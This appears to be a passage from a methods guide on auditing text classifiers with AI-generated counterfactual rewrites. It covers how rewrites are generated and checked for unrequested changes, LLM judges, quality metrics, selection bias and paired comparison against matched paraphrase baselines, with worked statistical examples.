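A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next piece of text from options with different probabilities, and the temperature setting controls how often it picks less likely ones. At a low temperature, repeated requests return nearly the same rewrite, which makes an audit easier to reproduce but makes the result depend on one phrasing. A higher temperature gives more variety but also more rewrites that stray from the instruction. Fryer and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and limited each choice to the 40 most likely options. They didn't filter responses by LaMDA's own safety scores,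 because doing so left too little variety, and relied on human review instead.

Several variants per text show how much the result depends on phrasing. They add less precision than their number suggests, because variants of the same original are not independent. Let n be the number of texts and K the number of variants of each. If the true effect varies between texts with variance B, and the measured effect varies between rewrites of the same text with variance V, the variance of the estimated average is

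B/n + V/(nK)

Suppose B and V are both 0.04. With 100 texts and one variant each, the standard error (the square root of this variance) is 0.028. Writing four variants of each text reduces it to 0.022. Using 200 texts with one variant each reduces it to 0.020 and takes half as many rewrites. An auditor with plenty of originals should usually add texts before adding variants. With several variants per text, the auditor should first average the results within each text, so that texts with more surviving variants don't count for more.

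At least part of the audit is worth repeating with a second generator, because repeated sampling from one cannot reveal its systematic tendencies. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used the same method with five models and had people judge the results. On a sample of 45 film reviews, the share of edits that reversed the sentiment ranged from 42% with Llama 3 70B to 67% with Qwen2.5 32B. The smaller Llama 3 8B reached 47%, so larger models did not always do better. If two generators give different effects, the auditor should report both effects and compare the rewrites to find out why.

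Language models fail to produce variants of some texts. In Sen and colleagues' study, Polyjuice returned nothing for 553 of the 1,244 sexist messages. ChatGPT sometimes refused to write hateful text, and the researchers removed refusals by searching for the phrase "As a language model". Refusals worded differently stayed in the data with the label "hate speech", and an auditor who missed them would score them as variants. When Sen and colleagues ranked the hate-speech edits by how hard they were for a classifier to learn, four of the five hardest were refusals from ChatGPT.

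Removing every refusal can bias the average effect if the generator mostly refuses one kind of text. For example, if the attribute changes the score by 0.1 in 80 mild comments and by 0.5 in 20 harsh ones, the average effect is 0.18. If the generator refuses 15 of the harsh comments, the average over the rest is 0.12. The auditor should record which originals have no variant and compare them with the others. A second generator or a human editor may fill the gaps. If not, the auditor should limit the conclusion to the kinds of text that remain.

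### Edits chosen because they flip the classifier

Some recent tools, like the search by Ross and colleagues, generate edits meant to change a classifier's answer, so their output is unsuitable for estimating average sensitivity.

*FITCF* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) starts with a BERT classifier trained on the task, such as sorting news articles into four topics. For each article, a separate method estimates how much each word contributed to BERT's prediction. A language model then receives the most influential words and rewrites the article to change its topic.

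FitCF adds worked examples to this request. It groups the texts in the dataset by similarity, takes those nearest the centre of each group, and rewrites them as described above. It then runs BERT on both versions of each text and keeps only the pairs for which the prediction changed. These pairs (ten for news articles, eight for film reviews) become examples in the prompt for each new text.

The final edits don't have to pass this test, but filtering the examples can still raise the flip rate. With Qwen2.5 72B as the generator and one of the four methods for finding influential words, 77% of news edits changed the predicted topic when FitCF filtered the examples, compared with 34% when it didn't. With the other three methods, filtering changed the flip rate by at most 5 percentage points.

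iFlip, the method that Wang, Wang and Feldhus propose, tests the final edits directly. The generator writes an edit meant to produce a chosen label, and the classifier labels it. If the chosen label appears, iFlip stops and keeps the edit. If not, the generator tries again with some feedback, for up to five more rounds. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of influential words or a written critique by the language model. With Llama 3.3 70B and written critiques, iFlip changed BERT's prediction for 90% of news articles, while a single direct request managed 42%. With OLMo 2, trying again without any feedback already reached 74%, and the most effective kind of feedback raised this to 80%.

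Repeatedly rewriting a text until the classifier's answer flips raises the flip rate even when the target attribute has no effect. Suppose any rewording has a 10% chance of flipping the answer. One rewrite per text gives a flip rate of about 10%. If the auditor allows up to six independent attempts per text and stops at the first flip, the rate rises to 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%.

Average scores have the same problem. If 10 of 100 rewrites raise the score by 0.3, 10 lower it by 0.3 and 80 leave it unchanged, the average effect is zero. But an auditor who keeps only the rewrites that push a text above the threshold for a positive label is left with rewrites that all raised the score, and will estimate the effect as 0.3.

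Wang and colleagues also tested whether edits selected using BERT changed the answers of a second classifier, RoBERTa. OLMo 2 rewrote the first of two sentences to change the logical relation between them. The single-request edits, which had not gone through any selection, changed BERT's answer in 30.5% of cases and RoBERTa's in 58.6%. The edits iFlip made using written critiques changed BERT's answer in 63.8% of cases but RoBERTa's in only 44.4%. This suggests that many of iFlip's edits relied on quirks of BERT, the classifier it used to select them.

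A flip is also not an error if the edit changed the correct label, for example by turning a sports story into a business story. Other models cannot yet reliably spot such cases. Even the best automatic judges in *Truth or Twist?* differed from human raters by an average of 22.78 percentage points on the share of labels that had changed.

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes a use of Polyjuice in which the user generates many edits and keeps those that change the prediction most. An auditor can make the same mistake of selecting on the outcome without such a tool, by writing five variants of each text and reporting the one with the largest effect.

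Keeping only variants that barely change the prediction hides a classifier's sensitivity. *NOMATTERXAI* (Nguyen, Michels and colleagues, 2025) replaces words with opposites, such as "he" with "she", to show which details are irrelevant to a prediction. The program starts with the least influential words and accepts a swap only if the label stays the same and its probability moves by no more than 0.05. It found such edits for up to 95% of texts. This does not show that gender has no effect on the classifier, because the program rejects any swap that would have revealed an effect.

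An auditor can still discard a faulty variant, such as one that dropped a fact or kept the original tone, but should decide from the text alone, before seeing the classifier's score.

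## Finding unwanted changes in the variants

Even careful instructions leave some off-target changes in the variants, so auditors need to check the variants before running the classifier on them.

### What generators change without being asked

The table gives an example of each common kind of change. The last example comes from *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, and the others are invented.

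| Unrequested change | Requested edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and grammar | Make it negative | "Lovely staff, definately coming back" | "Rude staff, definitely not coming back" |
| Length | Make it polite | "Send me the invoice." | "Could you please send me the invoice when you have a moment? Thank you." |
| Fluency | Make it positive | "Sound bad, cuts out, I send back." | "The sound is excellent and never cuts out, so I am keeping it." |
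| Hedging | Make it less angry | "Your update broke my login!" | "It seems the update may have affected my login." |
| Facts | Make it formal | "Waited 3 hrs, got $40 back" | "I received a partial refund after a considerable wait." |
| Correct label | Reword it slightly | "This movie is great" | "This movie is supposed to be great" |

In the last example, the writer of the original liked the film, but the writer of the variant may not have, so a sentiment classifier would be correct to give the variant a lower score.

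Some of these changes tend to occur together because generators push texts towards polished prose, as van Nuenen found in *Voice Under Revision* (2026). GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote 300 personal stories under three different instructions. For each of the 13 style features tracked, all three models shifted the stories in the same direction. Contractions, first-person pronouns and function words (such as "the" and "of") became rarer, while words got longer and punctuation more elaborate. This happened even when the models were only asked to rewrite the story. Asking them to preserve the author's voice made the changes 32% smaller but left their direction the same. It reduced additions, such as dramatic phrasing, more than removals, such as lost contractions. Changing the temperature made little difference.

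Generators also remove content. In *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals*, a 2024 comparison of six language models, GPT-4 sometimes altered or left out violent and sexual details when asked to reverse the sentiment of a film review. An auditor who tested a toxicity filter with such variants might attribute a lower score to the new sentiment when the missing details caused it.

### Checking the target attribute

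The auditor should first check that each variant has the new value of the target attribute. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) gives examples of failed edits that were meant to reverse an opinion about one aspect of a product. One generator replaced "easy to use" with "bad laptop", which made the review negative but removed the opinion on ease of use. Another edit gave a mixed opinion of the same aspect, calling it "poor and smooth".

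A language model can check thousands of variants, but its answers depend on how the auditor asks. In the 2024 comparison, researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 texts that people had edited, each with a label, and asked how well the label fitted on a scale from 1 to 4. For one set of texts, they deliberately used wrong labels. The table shows how often each model accepted a wrong label by rating it 3 or 4.

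| Judge | Film reviews | Sentence pairs, first sentence edited | Sentence pairs, second sentence edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 22.6% | 94.4% | 96.5% |
| GPT-4 | 1.1% | 40.5% | 42.1% |

GPT-3.5 rejected almost none of the wrong labels on sentence pairs. When it had to choose one of the three possible labels, it was right for 55% and 63% of the same kinds of pairs, compared with 33% for guessing. The judge should therefore identify the tone or label from the variant alone, without information about what the edit was meant to achieve. Both models are now old, but this precaution takes no extra work.

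The same study had GPT-4 grade edits by people and by all six models. It gave its own hate-speech edits an average of 3.67 out of 4 and human edits 3.26. The researchers then read 14 film reviews for which GPT-4 had rated its own edit above an expert's on every criterion, and they disagreed with its scores in 12 cases. GPT-4 also gave full marks to a useless edit of its own. The task was to change a description of a photo shoot so that it implied the sentence "The photographer is taking a photo of a dog." GPT-4 replaced the whole description with that sentence, which meets the requirement only trivially.

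Wang and colleagues examined how much the choice of judge matters in *Truth or Twist?*. Four generators from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families edited news articles to change their topic, film reviews to reverse their sentiment, and sentence pairs to change their logical relation. Fifteen judge models then labelled the results. For comparison, 90 people labelled the edits of 45 texts from each dataset, with two people per edit. The judges fell into groups according to their relation to the generator:

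- the generator itself
- a model from the same family
- a "distilled" model, which has the generator's architecture but learned from the output of a stronger third model
- an independent model trained on the dataset
- an independent model without that training

Wang and colleagues ranked the judges by how close their count of successful edits came to the human count. Independent models that were not trained on the dataset had the best average rank, 4.15. Distilled models averaged 5.58, and independent models trained on the dataset averaged 5.86. They suspect that familiarity with the dataset, or similarity to the generator, biases a judge's labels.

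The next table shows the share of edits made by Qwen2.5 14B, with one of the study's two editing methods, that each judge counted as successful.

| Judge | News articles | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 58% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B (independent, not trained on the dataset) | 71% | 93% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 14B (the generator itself) | 58% | 93% | 84% |
| BERT (independent, trained on the dataset) | 27% | 87% | 73% |

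BERT was the most accurate of these three models on the original news articles, scoring 95% against 80% for Phi-4, yet it missed most of the successful news edits. A model that performs well on ordinary texts may therefore still misjudge edited ones. But the ranking is only an average. On film reviews, all three models counted far too many successes compared with the human labels, and BERT came closest. The human labels are also uncertain, because agreement between annotators was only moderate (0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and Wang and colleagues suspect that inserted keywords influenced people's labels for the sentence pairs.

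An auditor should therefore choose a judge that comes from a different model family than the generator and wasn't trained on the dataset. People should also label a random sample of the variants. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), a study of whether classifiers can identify a writer's native language after AI rewriting, follows a weaker version of this rule, in which no model classifies a text that it rewrote. The audited classifier shouldn't be the judge either, because the auditor would then be selecting variants by the outcome that the audit measures.

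### Checking the meaning and the correct label

A simple program can catch some changes of meaning. In *VoirDire*, Shin and Sala (2026) rewrote texts to find out which stylistic features influence panels of language-model judges. They kept a rewrite only if it preserved every number, contained as many negations as the original and added no web links. It also had to share enough content words with the original, measured as the number found in both texts divided by the number found in either. The required overlap and length depended on the edit. A more concise version needed an overlap of at least 0.55 and between 55% and 92% of the original length, while a more hedged version needed an overlap of at least 0.70.

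One restaurant review passed all these checks even though the rewrite weakened its praise. The instruction was to shorten the review and preserve its sentiment. In the original, the writer liked the place "a lot better" since it moved and wrote "I love the outside patio and bar area." In the shorter version, the writer likes the place "more" and calls the patio and bar area "nice". No number or negation changed, but the weaker praise matters because the judges had to predict the star rating. Shin and Sala acknowledge that their checks cannot guarantee that the property being judged stays the same.

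Finding dropped or altered claims usually requires a reader or a language model. In *SlopShape* (2026), a study of AI-written commercial web content, language models rewrote their own blog posts and a judge compared all 1,450 pairs. In the final set, 98.2% of the posts kept every claim, and the others differed in single details. (A later section describes a similar check on news articles.) An auditor can make such a check more reliable by having the judge list the claims in the original and look for each one in the variant. The judge can then list the variant's claims and look for them in the original to find any that the generator added.

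Whether a small factual change matters depends on the classifier. Changing "three hours" to "several hours" is probably harmless when testing a sentiment classifier, but it could justify a lower score from a program that ranks complaints by urgency. For a fake-news detector, any altered fact may change the correct label.

To check a variant's correct label, people can label the original and the variant separately, without seeing the classifier's output. They should also be able to answer that no label fits. One failed edit in *Truth or Twist?* was meant to turn a baseball report into business news. The pitcher Randy Johnson, who had struck out 14 batters in the original, "struck out 14 deals in 8 1/3 quarters" in the variant. A judge model eventually labeled the variant business news, but the text has no sensible topic, so a classifier's response to it would reveal little about real articles.

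### Edit distance, embedding similarity and perplexity

Researchers often summarise the quality of edits with three automatic measures. These are easy to compute and useful for finding outliers, but a variant can score well on all three and still contain serious off-target changes.

Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Dividing it by the length of the original makes it comparable across texts of different lengths. Inserting one word turns "The hotel is safe at night" into "The hotel is not safe at night", so the distance is 1/6, or about 0.17, even though the meaning is reversed. A faithful paraphrase that replaces most of the words gets a much larger distance.

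Embedding similarity is meant to capture meaning instead of wording. A language model called an encoder converts each text into a list of numbers (an embedding), and texts with related content get similar lists. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖a‖ is the length of a as a vector. A value of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction. In van Nuenen's study, the average similarity between stories and their rewrites was between 0.84 and 0.90, compared with 0.22 for random pairs. All 13 features of style had shifted in these same rewrites, so a high similarity shows that a rewrite is still about the same things, but not that its style is intact. A rewrite with a wrong date or price can also have a high similarity, since one detail contributes little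 to the embedding of a long text.

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. If p(zᵢ) is the probability the model gives to the i-th word after reading the words before it, and the text has n words, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(zᵢ))

If a model gave every word in a text a probability of 1/50, the text would have a perplexity of 50, though in practice models work with word fragments. Researchers usually treat low perplexity as a sign of fluency. But it doesn't measure whether a text is true or faithful to the original, and it depends heavily on genre. In the 2024 comparison, the perplexity of human edits was about 50 for film reviews and 229 for hate speech, because the hate speech tweets contained slang and unusual spellings.

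The table gives that study's results for film reviews. Each model saw a similar review with a human edit, then followed three steps: find the words that determine the sentiment, choose replacements and insert them. The flip rate is the share of edits that a separate sentiment classifier assigned to the intended label.

| Writer | Perplexity | Edit distance | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 48 | 0.14 | 86% |
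| Experts | 51 | 0.16 | 81% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50 | 0.16 | 80% |
| GPT-4 | 49 | 0.29 | 94% |
| Llama 2 7B | 47 | 0.64 | 78% |
| Llama 2 70B | 34 | 1.37 | 93% |
| Mistral 7B | 49 | 1.06 | 95% |
| Mistral 56B | 36 | 0.57 | 95% |

Auditors should be wary of Llama 2 70B's edits, even though it has the lowest perplexity and a high flip rate. Its distance of 1.37 means it made more changes than the original has words, so it must have added a lot of text. Its low perplexity is also a concern, because variants that are more fluent than their originals differ from them in more than sentiment. A variant's perplexity should be close to the original's rather than as low as possible. For edits to the second sentence of a pair, the flip rate was 80% for people, 66% for GPT-4 and at most 47% for the other models.

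### Whether the edits fall on the right words

None of these measures takes into account where in the text the changes are. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, propose one that does. They tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, on film reviews and sentence pairs. Each model labelled a text, edited it so that its own label would change, and then labelled the edited version. The texts came from a benchmark in which people had marked the passages that justify the correct label. The new measure, evidence-supported modification precision (ESMP), is the share of edits that fall inside those passages:

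ESMP = edits inside marked passages / all edits

If a model makes ten edits to a review and six of them are in passages that people marked as relevant, its ESMP is 0.6. The smallest models averaged between 0.26 and 0.34, depending on the model family and task, and the largest between 0.50 and 0.59. Even the largest models therefore made 40% to 50% of their edits outside the marked passages.

The prompting method with the highest ESMP may not have the highest flip rate. Having the models list the words behind their decision and then change only those gave the highest ESMP of three prompting methods in 15 of 20 comparisons. But the flip rate was most often highest (in 12 of 20) when the models simply made the edit in the same conversation as their first label. Similarity can also be misleading when taken alone. With the word-listing method, the smallest Llama model produced edited film reviews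 with an embedding similarity of 0.88 to the originals, but only 3.5% of the edits changed the model's label.

Kalyvas and colleagues designed ESMP to study how models explain their decisions, but someone auditing a sentiment classifier could also use it to find unnecessary edits. A low value is a reason to read the edits outside the marked passages, though some of these may be appropriate because annotators may have overlooked relevant words. A high value doesn't rule out unnecessary edits, since a corrected typo inside a marked passage counts as a well-placed edit. For attributes such as politeness, the auditor would usually have to mark the relevant words first.

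### Comparing the two arms

Even if each variant looks acceptable by itself, small changes can add up to a systematic difference between the texts with the target attribute and the texts without it. The auditor should measure features such as length, typos, contractions, commas and hedging words, and compare their averages between the two groups. Dividing each difference by the feature's standard deviation puts all the features on one scale. The average shift in van Nuenen's rewrites was large, ranging from 0.60 to 1.45 standard deviations depending on the model.

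Averages can also hide unwanted changes. If a generator lengthens short texts and shortens long ones, the mean length may stay the same. If the audit rewrites texts in both directions and the generator always corrects typos, the two arms may contain equally many typos even though every original has more than its variant. The auditor should therefore compare originals with variants separately for each direction.

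When a language model measures the features, some of the difference between an original and its variant is noise. In a spot check of 20 posts for *SlopShape*, 16.0% of the answers about a post's features changed after rewriting, but 10.9% changed when the same text was scored twice. Scoring some originals twice shows how much disagreement to expect when the text hasn't changed.

A leakage test combines many features at once. The auditor trains a simple model to tell variants from originals using off-target features alone. If the model succeeds on new texts, information about which arm a text belongs to has "leaked" into features that should have stayed the same, and the audited classifier could react to them too. The test has four steps:

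1. Choose the features and leave out any that express the target attribute. In an audit of politeness, the model should not see "please" or "sorry".
2. Divide the source texts into a training set and a test set, with each original and its variant in the same set. Otherwise the model may recognise a text by its topic.
3. Train a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability that a text is a variant.
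4. Measure its performance on the test set and look at the largest weights to see which features gave the variants away.

A common measure of performance is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen variant a higher score than a randomly chosen original. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Testing pairs is better than testing individual texts. Suppose the originals are spread evenly between 20 and 200 words and every variant is exactly three words longer than its original. A model given one text at a time achieves an AUC of only about 0.52, because a 103-word text could be an original or a variant. A model given both texts of a pair can identify the variant every time, because it is always the longer one. To test pairs, the auditor puts the two texts in random order, subtracts the second text's features from the first's, and trains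 the model to predict whether the original or the variant came first.

Simple models can be very good at this kind of task. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) used a classifier that relies only on word frequencies to identify which of seven language models had written a passage, and it was right 98.7% of the time. Accuracy fell to 29.0% after a language model rewrote the passages in another style, but the passages could still be distinguishable from the study's human-written texts. A rewrite may therefore make the original model harder to identify without removing the general signs of machine writing.

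A different prompt or generator may not remove the unwanted changes. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2026) studied a benchmark in which a search model has to match maths problems with versions rewritten by Google's Gemini. A search model trained on rewrites by a different language model, using the benchmark's own prompt, scored 45 points higher on the easiest problems than one trained on pairs that no language model had written. Training on rewrites from two unrelated prompts gave 30 and 22 points of that advantage, while training on text machine-translated into another language and back gave fewer than 2. The search models had apparently learned something that rewrites by language models have in common, whatever the prompt.

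An audit can still be right when the AUC is high, because the classifier may ignore the features that differ. A low AUC doesn't prove that the variants are free of unwanted changes, since the test covers only the chosen features and a logistic regression can miss combinations of them. If the test shows a clear difference, the auditor can revise the instruction and try again on new texts, or use the double-rewrite check, which compares two texts that have both passed through the generator.

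### How discarding variants biases the result

Removing faulty variants can bias the average effect, just as removing refusals can. In Shin and Sala's study, the language-model rewrites of research papers from the Review-5K dataset failed the check on numbers, and only changes made by fixed rules remained. If an auditor's collection mixes short, simple texts with long, technical ones, a check like this could remove most of the technical texts and bias the average toward the simple ones.

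Suppose an auditor wants to know how much politeness lowers the urgency score of customer complaints. The auditor has the generator rewrite 100 polite complaints to be blunt and 100 blunt ones to be polite. The rewrite succeeds for 90% of the polite complaints but only 60% of the blunt ones, because some of those are so angry that the generator either leaves them rude or drops half the facts. In both directions, the generator fails on the hardest texts, which are also the ones where politeness affects the score most.

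| | Polite originals made blunt | Blunt originals made polite |
|---|---|---|
| Successful rewrites | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Effect in these texts | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Effect in the lost texts | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| True average effect | 0.12 | 0.32 |

The true average over all 200 complaints is 0.22. If the auditor discards the failures and averages the remaining 150 pairs, the result is (90 × 0.10 + 60 × 0.20) / 150 = 0.14. Part of the error arises because the first group now has more pairs than the second, but weighting the groups equally again raises the estimate only to 0.15. Most of the error comes from the hard texts missing within each group, and reweighting the two groups cannot replace them.

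Keeping the failed variants would lower the estimate further, to 0.105 if they get the same scores as their originals. That figure measures the effect of asking the generator to change the tone, whether or not it did.

The auditor should report the success rate for each direction and calculate how much the lost texts could change the estimated effect. Suppose urgency scores range from 0 to 1, and the lost originals score 0.7 on average if blunt and 0.3 if polite. A missing polite version of a blunt complaint could score anything from 0 to 1, so the average effect of bluntness in those texts must lie between −0.3 and 0.7. The same limits apply to the lost polite complaints. Combining them with the 150 measured pairs gives an overall effect between 0.03 and 0.28. This range includes the true value but is too wide to be very useful.

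To narrow the range, the auditor can have people rewrite a random sample of the 50 lost complaints. If these rewrites are sound, their effects will average about 0.46, the true mean for the lost texts. Weighting the two groups by size then gives an overall mean effect of (150 × 0.14 + 50 × 0.46) / 200 = 0.22. A sample of 20 complaints would estimate the 0.46 only roughly, but it would represent the texts that the generator could not handle.

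## Comparing the effect with that of ordinary paraphrases

A variant can pass every check and still change the classifier's output for a reason unrelated to the target attribute, because rewording a text without changing its meaning sometimes changes a language model's answer. Yang and colleagues measured this with 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. They left out questions in which the patient's gender is clinically relevant. Swapping the gender terms in the rest changed the answers of an 8-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family 14.9% of the time, compared with 14.1% for rewording one sentence and leaving the gender alone.

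The second rate, the paraphrase baseline, suggests that many of the answers would have changed after any small edit. An auditor who measured only the first rate might miss this and conclude that one diagnosis in seven depends on the patient's gender.

### Why the test has to be paired

The two rates correspond to 137 and 130 questions, a difference of seven. To judge whether this is more than chance would produce, we need to know how many questions flipped under both edits. The table shows two hypothetical cases that match these totals. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two edits were equally disruptive.

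| | Flipped by both edits | Only by the gender swap | Only by the paraphrase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large overlap | 130 | 7 | 0 | 0.008 |
| Small overlap | 30 | 107 | 100 | 0.34 |

A question that flips under both edits doesn't show which edit has the stronger effect, so only questions that flip under exactly one edit count. Seven out of seven such questions flipping under the same edit would rarely happen by chance, but a split of 107 to 100 would not be unusual. A test for two separate samples would ignore the overlap and return about 0.32 in both cases.

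Yang and colleagues used a paired bootstrap. They drew 919 questions at random, with replacement, from the original 919, keeping each question's results under both edits together, and calculated the difference in flip rates. In 27% of 10,000 such draws, the gender swap flipped no more answers than the paraphrase did. The difference of seven could therefore easily be due to chance.

The larger model, with 70 billion parameters, gave a different result. It changed its answers less often overall than the smaller model, but it changed 7.4% of them after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a significant difference (p = 0.038).

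### Building a paraphrase of the right size

A paraphrase that replaces one word is a much milder edit than one that rewrites every sentence. Yang and colleagues therefore produce a separate paraphrase for each text and each edit under test:

1. They make the edit and count how many tokens (words or word fragments) it changes, as a percentage of the original's length.
2. They ask a language model, GPT-5.2, to reword the original so that the same percentage of tokens changes and the meaning stays the same.
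3. They measure the result. If it misses the target by more than half a percentage point, they tell the model how much it changed and ask again, up to 50 times.
4. If no attempt comes close enough, they keep the closest one that doesn't exceed the target.
5. They run the classifier on the original, the variant and the paraphrase, and compare the two changes in output.

One of their texts is a 58-token post by a 28-year-old woman whose arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes one token, and so does the matching paraphrase, which turns a "somewhat intense ache" into a "fairly intense ache".

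To find out whether the paraphrases needed to match the edits in size, researchers paraphrased 100 patient descriptions at five strengths and asked Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model from 2024, whether each patient could manage at home. When the paraphrases changed 5% of the tokens, 6% of the answers flipped. When they changed 60%, 14% flipped. A gender swap usually changes very few tokens, so comparing it with a heavy paraphrase could hide a real effect. Comparing a heavy stylistic edit with a one-word paraphrase could make an effect of the edit's size look like an effect of style.

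The matching worked well for small edits, and 98% of the paraphrases paired with gender edits were within the tolerance. It often failed for large ones. To make the post about sneezing more expressive, the generator changed, added or removed 222 tokens, almost four times the length of the original, and the closest acceptable paraphrase reached only 142. Of the 196 paraphrases with a target above 20%, only 43 were within the tolerance, and the rest changed too little. A baseline that is too mild makes it easier for the edit under test to look significant, so findings of an effect in heavily edited texts are less convincing, while findings of no effect are more convincing.

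### Measuring changes that don't flip a label

Suppose a classifier gives a text a 0.95 probability of "yes", and an edit lowers it to 0.85. The probability of "no" has tripled, from 0.05 to 0.15, but the predicted label is still "yes", so the edit doesn't count toward the flip rate.

Two other measures compare the probabilities directly. Let P be the probabilities for the original and Q those for the edited text. The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) adds up, over the possible answers k,

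KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(k) log₂(P(k)/Q(k))

In the example, this is 0.95 × log₂(0.95/0.85) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.15), or about 0.073. KL is zero if nothing changes and has no upper limit. It also depends on which text comes first. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) removes that dependence by comparing both sets of probabilities with their average, M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

JSD ranges from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for probabilities with no overlap. Here M is 0.90 for "yes" and 0.10 for "no", and the JSD is about 0.021.

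Neither measure shows the direction of the change. An auditor can find it from the log-odds of "yes", ln(p/(1 − p)), which fall from 2.94 to 1.73 in the example. The table compares this edit with one that has the opposite effect.

| Measure | "Yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85 | "Yes" rises from 0.85 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Label flips | No | No |
| KL | 0.073 | 0.101 |
| JSD | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Change in log-odds | −1.21 | +1.21 |

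Mutual information (MI) works on the labels of the whole collection. It measures how much the original's label reveals about the variant's label:

MI = Σ p(a, b) log₂(p(a, b)/(p(a) p(b)))

Here p(a, b) is the share of texts with label a before the edit and b after it, p(a) is the share with label a before the edit, and p(b) is the share with label b after it. Suppose 50 of 100 originals get "yes" and 50 get "no". If no label flips, MI is 1. If five flip in each direction, MI falls to 0.53. But if all 100 flip, MI is 1 again, because the old label still predicts the new one perfectly. Yang and colleagues therefore also report phi, the correlation between the two sets of labels, which is 1 when every label stays the same and −1 when every label flips.

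To estimate a direction, they use a regression:

Δᵢ = β dᵢ + εᵢ

Δᵢ is the log-odds score of variant i minus the score of its matched paraphrase. In an audit of gender, dᵢ is +1 if the edit made the person female and −1 if it made the person male, and εᵢ is the part of Δᵢ that the edit's direction doesn't explain. If half the edits go each way, β is half the difference between the two groups' averages of Δᵢ, so a shift that occurs equally in both groups cancels out.

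In simulations with known effect sizes, JSD and KL detected moderate effects that the flip rate, MI and phi mostly missed. JSD and KL require the classifier's probabilities, which the developers of some commercial models don't provide.

### What remained after the comparison

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) tests how medical language models respond to changes in how a case is described. Llama 3 8B edited patient descriptions in four ways: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding hedges such as "maybe", and adding expressive words such as "wow" and "really". Four language models and 36 medical students then decided whether each patient could manage at home, should come to a clinic, and needed resources such as a lab test. The mutual information between answers before and after the edits was lower for the models than for the students in nearly all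 cases. Gourabathina and colleagues concluded that gender and style influence language models more than they influence clinicians. They did not compare the edits with paraphrases.

Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 descriptions and two Llama 3.1 models. They ran 120 tests comparing the edits with matched paraphrases, covering four edits, three questions, five measures and the two models. To limit false positives, they required p < 0.05/12 within each group of 12 tests. Only five tests met this threshold, all for the expressive edit on the smaller model. Three of the five measure the change on the question about managing at home and the other two on the question about visiting a clinic, so they amount to two findings.

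The choice of baseline mattered a lot for the style edits. The next table shows the smaller model's flip rate on managing at home minus the flip rate for each of two baselines, in percentage points. The second baseline adds only the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment."

| Edit | Compared with a matched paraphrase | Compared with an added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 0 | +2 |
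| Gender removed | −2 | −1 |
| Hedging added | 0 | +12 |
| Expressive words added | +17 | +26 |

Hedging seems to have a clear effect when the baseline is an added sentence, but it also changes far more of the text. The difference disappears when the baseline is a paraphrase that changes about as much text as hedging does. Neither gender edit differed significantly from either baseline.

The models' MI may also be low because nearly all their answers were the same, which keeps MI low however stable the answers are. The smaller Llama model recommended resources for 99% of the unedited descriptions. If it never changed an answer, its MI on that question would be 0.08, while someone who said "yes" half the time and changed one answer in ten would score 0.53. The medical students gave more varied answers than the models, so part of their higher MI may come from how MI is calculated. Gourabathina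 and colleagues could still be right that language models change their answers more often than clinicians do. Yang and colleagues tested whether gender was the reason, and had no human answers to compare with the models' answers.

They also compared the edits with the models' own randomness by asking for ten answers to each unchanged text. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) proposes a similar test, in which an edit has to shift a model's responses by more than they vary anyway. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 exceeded this random variation, but 12 of the 14 were not significant against matched paraphrases. Asking the same question twice reveals how often an answer changes by chance, but not how often it changes because of wording. (The two comparisons also used different statistics, which may account for some of the gap.)

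The test might have found so little because it cannot detect effects. As a positive control, Yang and colleagues used the question "Is this patient male?", and the flip rate exceeded the paraphrase baseline by 84 percentage points for the smaller model and 96 for the larger. As a negative control, they asked the same question after making the patient one year older, and found no clear difference from a paraphrase. These controls rule out a broken test, but they show little about how well it detects moderate effects, because one effect is very large and the other is close to zero.

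The method found a smaller effect in Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. Yang and colleagues used 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, swapped the gender in each, and asked two Qwen3 models for the person's profession. Making the subject female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit. If the two professions had been equally likely, this would have reduced the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. But most biographies made the profession obvious, and the log-odds varied between texts with a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so this shift rarely changed the label. The gender swap changed the label only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the flip rate no longer showed a significant effect for the smaller model, while JSD, KL and the regression still did.

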